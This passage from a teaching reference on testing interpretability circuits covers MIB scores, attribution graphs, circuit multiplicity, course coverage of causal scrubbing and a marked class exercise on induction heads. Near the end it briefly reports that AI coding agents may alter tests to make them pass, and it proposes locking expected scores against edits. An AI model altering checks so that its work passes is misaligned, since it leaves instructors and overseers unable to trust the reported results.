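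| By choosing whole components | 0.24 to 0.36 |

Random circuits of every tested size, up to half of the edges, score as if they recovered nothing. The best methods recover nearly everything with a small fraction of the edges. Choosing whole components does worse because each component includes all its outgoing edges.

Circuits small enough for a person to read hardly affect these scores. Circuit size is plotted on a linear scale from 0% to 100% of the edges, so circuits below 1% cover only a hundredth of the range. A student who wants a small circuit should look at the left end of the curve rather than the score.

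A good curve doesn't guarantee the right edges either. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do IOI with a known circuit, then scored each method on how well it ranked the true edges above the others. Patching each edge in turn was the best method on GPT-2 small, but it scored 0.28 on this test, compared with 0.44 for random ranking and 0.81 for the best method. Patching each edge is slow and was done on fewer examples, which may explain some of the low score, and the two models are different. Still, the result is surprising if faithfulness is treated as a stand-in for correctness.

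### Attribution graphs for a single prompt

All the tests so far require a hypothesis or a candidate circuit, which an attribution graph helps a student find. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. For one prompt, the graph shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the predicted token.

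The features don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, and the graph represents the difference as error nodes. These have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so they show where unexplained influence enters the computation. In graphs made with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, an average of 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest to error nodes. For one deliberately garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

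This 61% measures the strength of the arrows in the graph, not how well the model works after an intervention, so it isn't comparable with a causal scrubbing score. The graph matches the model's output exactly, but only because the method adds the errors back in. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and check them by changing features in the real model. When they ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects. Differences between the graph's predictions and the model grew from layer to layer.

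For the two circuits in this reference, the method has a more serious gap. It takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. The researchers tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The graph showed that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before it, which is what the induction explanation claims. A graph for IOI would presumably have the same problem, since the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) mention later work that tries to add attention to the graphs.

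Their paper introduces the open tool that makes the method practical for a class. Students can draw graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B in a browser on Neuronpedia, without writing code. The Python version runs on Google Colab's free GPUs, but only with Gemma-2 2B. On their own hardware, students need at least 15 GB of GPU memory for that model and up to 40 GB for larger ones. The paper lists no transcoders for GPT-2 small, so students would be graphing an IOI sentence in a different model from the one where the published circuit was found.

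The tool can also intervene on features. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the top answer was "Austin" at 44%. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times the value they had on a similar prompt about Oakland. The top answer became "Sacramento" at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. This is good evidence that the features influence the answer. But such extreme values may never have occurred in the model before, a concern that led Redwood to choose resampling.

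### When several circuits pass the same test

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a student whose circuit passes should word the result more cautiously than "this is how the model does the task". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network under intervention, so even a perfect interchange score doesn't identify a unique algorithm.

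*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so it may not be limited to tiny networks. The alternatives exist in the undamaged model, which makes this problem distinct from that of backup heads, which take over after an ablation.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, from November 2026, measured how common alternative circuits are in three families of language models. The researchers tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical study would report. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so students should record the model's confidence on their prompts.

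It is less clear how much the alternatives matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes different structures that do the same job, so the choice between them may be harmless. But the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not functionally interchangeable. Nobody yet knows whether circuits built from features, such as attribution graphs, have the same problem.

If two students find different circuits that both pass, the best next step is to look for a prompt or a swap on which the circuits predict different results. If they can't find one, each can claim to have found a mechanism that fits the evidence, but not that it is the only one that does.

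### Matching the test to the question

Causal scrubbing is the natural choice for the textbook induction hypothesis, because all its claims are about which information reaches the heads. For IOI, I would start with an interchange intervention on the S-Inhibition Heads. It takes less work than scrubbing the full circuit, and the explanation predicts a clear change in the model's answer.

| Question | Test | Main cost | What it can miss |
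|---|---|---|---|
| Can everything I call irrelevant come from other inputs? | Causal scrubbing | A precise hypothesis and custom code | Parts of the hypothesis that do nothing |
| Does changing a feature change the answer as I predict? | Interchange intervention | An algorithm that predicts answers | Weak influences and omitted parts |
| Can the model do without this head? | Single-head ablation | One run per head | Heads with backups |
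| Is this circuit enough to do the task? | Faithfulness, with at least two kinds of ablation | A list of heads or edges | What the parts compute |
| Is the circuit too big, or does it leave something out? | Minimality and independence tests | Many runs with random edges | What the edges carry |
| Which search method finds the best circuits? | MIB's curves | Circuits of ten sizes | Whether the edges are the true ones |
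| What might explain this one prediction, and how much is unexplained? | Attribution graph | A trained transcoder | Why heads attend where they do |

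## Teaching the method: what courses have done, and a class exercise with marking criteria

Redwood Research once trained a group of researchers to use causal scrubbing, but courses in 2026 mostly assign it as reading or leave it out. A student who wants to use it will probably have to learn it alone or persuade an instructor to teach it.

### REMIX and its advice

REMIX was a month-long programme that Redwood Research first ran in the winter of 2022–23. Participants tried to explain behaviours similar to induction and IOI, and used causal scrubbing to write down and evaluate their hypotheses. REMIX was closer to a research sprint than a course. Redwood paid the participants and hoped to hire some of them.

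Redwood wanted many people to work on interpretability in parallel, but expected unreliable results because researchers had no clear standard of evidence for an explanation. Causal scrubbing derives its tests from the hypothesis, so a reviewer could check every project in the same way. Redwood acknowledged that the method can only reject hypotheses, never confirm them, but thought it would still make reviewing much more efficient. An instructor with 30 explanations to mark similarly needs a consistent and efficient way to check them.

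The programme opened with a week of training. Participants worked in pairs through a prepared curriculum on rewriting computational graphs and investigating model behaviours. Applicants needed basic Python, some linear algebra and ideally experience with a library such as PyTorch, but they didn't need experience of interpretability. Anyone who didn't understand transformers had to work through preparatory material and build a transformer first. These prerequisites would also suit a class.

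REMIX's training material included practical advice for people starting a project. Several points apply directly to student work:

- Make the first story about a mechanism too precise rather than too general, because it is easier to make progress when someone can prove you wrong.
- Write a second story about how you found the mechanism, with the shortest series of experiments that rules out the alternatives.
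- Explain what 0% and 100% mean whenever you report a metric.
- Compute several metrics and look at the whole distribution, because an experiment often measures something other than what you intended.
- Name every component and position that you mention more than three times. A bad name is better than none.

The material also explains how to separate features that normally occur together. In the original IOI sentences, the S-Inhibition Heads could have been directing the Name Movers' attention to the earlier "Bob", to position 11, to the token five places back, or to the second name. All four descriptions pick out the same token, so a swap that preserves one preserves them all. To test which one the heads use, a student has to write new sentences in which the four descriptions pick out different tokens.

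Students should also know why they keep seeing the same two circuits. Shlegeris warned at the time that Redwood had chosen behaviours such as IOI because they looked easy to explain, and guessed that most of what language models do depends on a huge number of correlations and heuristics. A class that studies only induction and IOI could easily conclude that most behaviours have a three-step explanation.

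### What courses include in 2026

The best-known practical course in this area is probably ARENA, a five-week programme in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. The topics listed for its interpretability week in June 2026 included induction heads, IOI, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but not causal scrubbing. *New ARENA material*, an announcement from earlier in the year, describes the new exercises on circuits and doesn't mention causal scrubbing either.

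Other people build courses on the notebooks ARENA publishes. One such course, arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, spends a week on the IOI notebook. Students must set up the task and complete the activation patching exercises, which copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Path patching and a full replication of the circuit are optional, as they were in an earlier version of arena-in-12-weeks. None of these descriptions includes a causal scrubbing exercise, so instructors can't assume the notebooks contain one, although an optional part might.

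Activation patching is good preparation, but it can give students a misleading idea of what matters. In the course's IOI exercise, the two prompts are identical except for the repeated name:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

Students patch each layer and position in turn and draw a heatmap of how far each patch restores the original answer. The bright cells are at the repeated name and the final token. The cell for the first "Mary" is always dark because the two prompts are identical up to that point, so the patch changes nothing. But the Name Movers copy the answer from that position. A student who based a hypothesis on the heatmap would leave that position out, and causal scrubbing would then replace "Mary" with a name from another sentence and severely reduce the model's performance. An instructor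 who already teaches the notebook could add this as a short demonstration of what causal scrubbing, a stricter test than patching, detects.

The word "ablation" can also confuse students. The same course's week on induction heads, arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, defines it as removing or zeroing a component. Students who learned the word there need to be told early that causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation.

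UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, gave causal scrubbing its own week, after a week on activation patching and just before one on causal abstraction. Students read Redwood's post and discussed its claims and how to evaluate them, but the schedule lists no coding. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, includes the post as one of 21 optional resources in *Unit 6* of its online course.

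Northeastern University's *Week 8* is about circuits and comes closer to causal scrubbing, though it doesn't use it. It covers path patching, automated circuit discovery and tests of faithfulness, with IOI as the main example. In a one-hour class exercise, students try to find the circuit a model uses to recognise puns. They spend the first 15 minutes compiling their earlier findings into a written hypothesis, the next 25 running an automated search and the last 20 checking the result with patching and ablation. The suggested wording for the hypothesis names the layers, positions and attention patterns that matter, but leaves out what should be safe to replace, which causal scrubbing would test.

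Stanford's published schedule for its spring 2026 course lists sessions on the theory of causal abstraction, causal mediation analysis and the design of counterfactuals, but none named after causal scrubbing. The final project counts for 75% of the grade. Under Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, students reproduce a key figure from a published paper and explain it, and graders check whether they reproduced the figure and whether another student could follow the explanation. These criteria suit a replication, but in a hypothesis test, rewarding students for reaching a published number would encourage them to adjust the hypothesis until they get it.

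### Nobody has measured whether it helps students

No study appears to have tested whether causal scrubbing makes students better at writing or judging explanations. The existing evidence is about related topics, and most of it comes from students rating themselves.

ARENA surveyed its 26 participants before and after the programme. Their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10, but ARENA did not test their skills or use a comparison group. Several participants found the interpretability week too intense, and some reported getting through only about half of the material. An instructor who wants to add causal scrubbing to a similar week should probably remove something else.

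Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report the closest controlled study in *PatchLens*. They built a browser tool that lets people without a technical background do activation patching by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. They randomly assigned 61 people to this tool or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the transformer architecture, then quizzed everyone on how language models produce text.

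| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average quiz score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in quiz scores runs from 2.78 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so it's unclear which tool taught more. The study had no quiz beforehand, so it doesn't show how much anyone learned. The questions covered text generation, not whether an experiment supports a conclusion.

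Self-ratings are a poor way to decide which of two teaching methods works better. The group that scored lower on the quiz rated its understanding slightly higher, although neither difference is statistically clear. Self-ratings do carry some information, since within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52.

Lincroft and colleagues also ran an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, who used a notebook to look at a model's intermediate predictions. Most found something interesting on a single prompt but had much more trouble designing an experiment that would support a general conclusion. One student noticed what looked like a gender stereotype in the middle layers but was unsure how to draw any firm conclusion from it.

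The researchers also point out that beginners can't easily tell a patch with no effect from a broken tool. Causal scrubbing makes this worse, because a correct hypothesis predicts no effect. A student whose code silently fails to replace anything will see a score of 100% and may well mistake it for success. Any exercise therefore needs to include a hypothesis that ought to fail.

According to its course schedule (Northeastern University, 2026), Northeastern invited students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes. That study may eventually provide better evidence. Meanwhile, an instructor could run a small experiment. The instructor would give everyone a few short write-ups with hidden flaws, such as a missing baseline, and count how many flaws they find. Half the class would then do the exercise below while the other half reads and discusses Redwood's post. The instructor would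 repeat the test with new write-ups before the two halves swap.

### A class exercise on induction

No class has tried the following exercise, so its timings and marks are starting points. *How ARENA course material gets made* recommends replicating a result before turning it into exercises, which is good advice here because the numerical results will depend on the model.

Students test the three textbook claims about induction heads on a two-layer attention-only model. The TransformerLens library provides pretrained models of this kind. The text consists of repeated random tokens, so students don't need to filter web pages and the right answer is obvious. The results will not be comparable with Redwood's 35% or 89%, which came from web text.

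Each test uses a pair of texts:

```
choose two different block lengths, L and M, from 20 to 30
real    = L random tokens, repeated until there are 60
partner = M random tokens, repeated until there are 60
score the model's loss on tokens 32 to 60 of the real text
```

Both texts start with whatever marker normally begins the model's input. This marker doesn't count towards the 60 tokens. Every real text has begun to repeat by token 31, so induction can predict all 29 scored tokens.

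The real text and its partner must have different block lengths, or the partner reveals the correct token. Suppose both texts repeat every 25 tokens. If the queries and keys come entirely from the partner, the induction head still attends to the token 24 places back, because that is where the match is in the partner text. The same position in the real text holds the correct token, so the head copies it even though its queries and keys carry no information about the real text. The IOI team's early averages leaked information in a similar way.

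Students work through six steps.

1. **Find the heads.** On a separate batch of texts, pick the first-layer head that attends most to the previous token. Then pick every second-layer head that puts at least, say, 30% of its attention on tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one.
2. **Write the claims.** Fill in the hypothesis template from earlier, with one claim each for values, queries and keys.
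3. **Predict the scores.** Write down a number for each claim and for all three together, with a reason, and decide what would count as failure. Hand this in before running anything.
4. **Check the code.** Run it on the toy model with three numbers, whose expected scores are known, and then do the two checks with identical and fully replaced texts.
5. **Run the tests** in the table below.
6. **Make one refinement**, predict its score and test it on new texts. Then list what remains unexplained.

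In the table, "real" and "partner" mean the whole input comes from that text. "Embedding only" means the token embedding comes from the real text and everything else from the partner. The entries for heads work the same way.

| Run | Values | Queries | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Real | Real | Real |
| Baseline | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| Values claim | Embedding only | Real | Real |
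| Queries claim | Real | Embedding only | Real |
| Keys claim | Real | Real | Previous-token head only |
| All three claims | Embedding only | Embedding only | Previous-token head only |
| Wrong hypothesis | Embedding only | Embedding only | A different first-layer head only |
| Leak check | Real | Partner | Partner |

This version leaves out Redwood's extra claims about how the previous-token head's attention varies. Including them would roughly double the code. If the model adds positional embeddings to the residual stream, students can leave them unchanged because they are the same in both texts.

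The wrong hypothesis contains exactly as many claims as the textbook one and differs only in the head it specifies, but it should score far lower. Students should choose the first-layer head that attends least to the previous token, since a head that sometimes attends to it could be partly responsible for the behavior. The leak check should score around 0% or below, because the head is matching against the wrong text.

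For the refinement, the separate scores show where to look. If the queries do worst, as they did in Redwood's experiment, students can let them include what the first-layer heads would add if each attended only to the current token. Call this amount `self`:

```
query input = embedding(real) + self(real)
            + layer 1 output(partner) - self(partner)
```

The second line contains everything the first-layer heads do beyond reading the current token, and it comes from the partner. The query still depends on only one token of the real text, so the hypothesis remains specific. A student could get a higher score by taking the whole query from the real text, but that would mean dropping the claim about queries.

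Students will want to use AI assistants for the code, and instructors have little reason to stop them. *New ARENA material* recommends that more people use language models to get through exercises faster and do by hand only the parts that seem worthwhile. It also warns that an AI agent asked to keep improving its code may alter the tests to make them pass. The instructor should therefore keep the expected toy scores in a file that students can't edit, and run the submitted code against it.

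### Time, hardware and a fallback

With helper functions for loading the model and replacing activations, the exercise should take about six or seven hours: 90 minutes in class for the first four steps, two hours for the runs, and three for the refinement and write-up. Students who haven't met induction heads before will need longer. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner's account of a related exercise, reports around eight hours of work, most of it on ARENA's teaching material.

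An ordinary laptop is fast enough for the exercise. A model with a 512-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 50,000 uses about 28 million weights per token, nearly all of them to produce the logits. This takes roughly 55 million operations per token, so a run with 500 pairs of 60 tokens takes about 1.7 trillion operations, or half a minute on a processor that performs 50 billion per second. All the runs together should take around five minutes.

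Memory is a bigger problem than speed. The logits for all 30,000 tokens would fill 6 GB, so students should process about 50 pairs at a time. *Finding circuits in language models* shows that larger models are manageable too. Its page runs GPT-2 small without a GPU, and its only warning is that the first load can take a minute.

For students who can't run the model, the instructor can do the runs and share a spreadsheet with one row per pair and one column per run. The spreadsheet holds 4,000 losses, which any computer can handle. These students still write the claims, make the predictions, calculate the scores and account for what is missing. The instructor can also prepare three refinements for them to choose from, and release each student's chosen column after receiving the prediction.

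### Marking criteria

A high score should earn nothing by itself, because the easiest way to raise it is to claim less.

| Part | Marks | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 25 | Each claim specifies what the test may replace, and each could be false while the others are true |
| Prediction | 10 | Numbers, reasons and a threshold for failure, all handed in before the runs |
| Baselines and checks | 25 | Original and baseline losses in nats, how the student produced them, and evidence that the code passed its checks |
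| Wrong hypothesis | 10 | As specific as the real one, with an explanation of its score |
| Refinement | 10 | One change, with a reason and a new prediction, tested on new texts |
| Accounting | 20 | The unexplained part in nats, with tested causes kept apart from guesses, and a list of what the test couldn't have detected |

Students lose no marks for a wrong prediction or for a refinement that makes the score worse. Penalizing these would give them a reason to predict results they had already seen. Baselines carry many marks because an error in them changes how every other number should be interpreted.

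*Finding circuits in language models* has similar requirements for its shorter patching report. Students state the metric, model and prompts, report the raw values used to calculate recovery, and give one reason the result might change in a broader experiment.

### Two sample answers

Both answers below are invented, as are their numbers. The first has the higher score.

> We tested whether the model does induction. Heads 1.2 and 1.5 look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Our explanation recovered 92% of the loss, so it is almost completely correct. We tried several changes and kept the best one. The other 8% is probably noise.

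This answer would get about 10 marks out of 100, mostly for naming the heads. The students don't say what the test replaced, so the 92% could come from all three claims or from the values alone. They give no baseline, prediction or wrong hypothesis. They kept the best of several changes without testing it on new texts, so some of the score may be luck. They could have calculated a standard error to check whether the remaining 8% was noise.

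> We claim that on repeated random tokens, heads 1.2 and 1.5 get their values and queries from the token embeddings and their keys from head 0.3. The test replaced all their other inputs with inputs from a text that repeats at a different distance. We predicted that the three claims together would recover 75% of the loss, and we set anything below 50% as a failure. The loss was 3.0 nats for the original model, 11.0 when both heads read only the partner text, and 7.8 for the scrubbed model (500 pairs, standard error 0.05). The claims recovered 40%, so our hypothesis failed. Tested separately, the claim about values scored 92%, keys 80% and queries 55%. When we named head 0.6 instead of head 0.3, the joint score was 3%, so it matters which head supplies the keys. The claim about queries scored lowest, so we revised it to include what the first-layer heads add when they attend only to the current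 token. We predicted 60%. On 500 new pairs, with the same original and baseline losses to one decimal place, the score was 65%, which leaves 2.8 nats unexplained. The queries may also use earlier tokens, but we didn't test this. Our claims don't cover what the heads do with the values, and we don't know whether the result holds on ordinary text.

This answer deserves more than 90 marks, even though the hypothesis failed its test. It gives the original and baseline losses, so a reader can convert every percentage into a loss, and it doesn't present the guess about earlier tokens as a finding. It loses a few marks for leaving out the code checks and the reasons for the predictions. It could also have mentioned that the baseline model is slightly worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

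### Common errors and how they show up

Most mistakes leave a recognisable pattern in the results, so students should look at all the runs together before interpreting any of them.

| Error | What the results look like |
|---|---|
| The code never replaces the activation, for example because of a misspelt component name | One claim scores exactly 100%, with the same loss as the original model to the last decimal place |
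| The partner is accidentally a copy of the real text | The baseline and original losses are identical, so the score divides by zero |
| Both texts repeat at the same distance | The leak check scores far above 0%, possibly close to 100% |
| The student scores tokens from the first block, before anything repeats | The original model's loss is much too high, since nothing could predict those tokens |
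| The student misses one of the induction heads | The baseline loss is only a little above the original, because the missing head still does the job |
| The student normalises each part of a head's input separately instead of normalising their sum | The scrubbed model doesn't match the original when each text is its own partner |
| The baseline sets the heads to zero instead of using the partner text | Replacing all three inputs with the partner's doesn't give 0% |
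| The student swaps the rules for queries and keys | The textbook hypothesis scores no better than the wrong one |
| The student treats all 14,500 scored tokens as independent | The standard error is too small, by a factor of up to 5.4, because the 29 tokens in a text share a partner |
| The student averages the three separate scores and calls the result the joint score | The reported figure doesn't match the loss from the run with all three claims |
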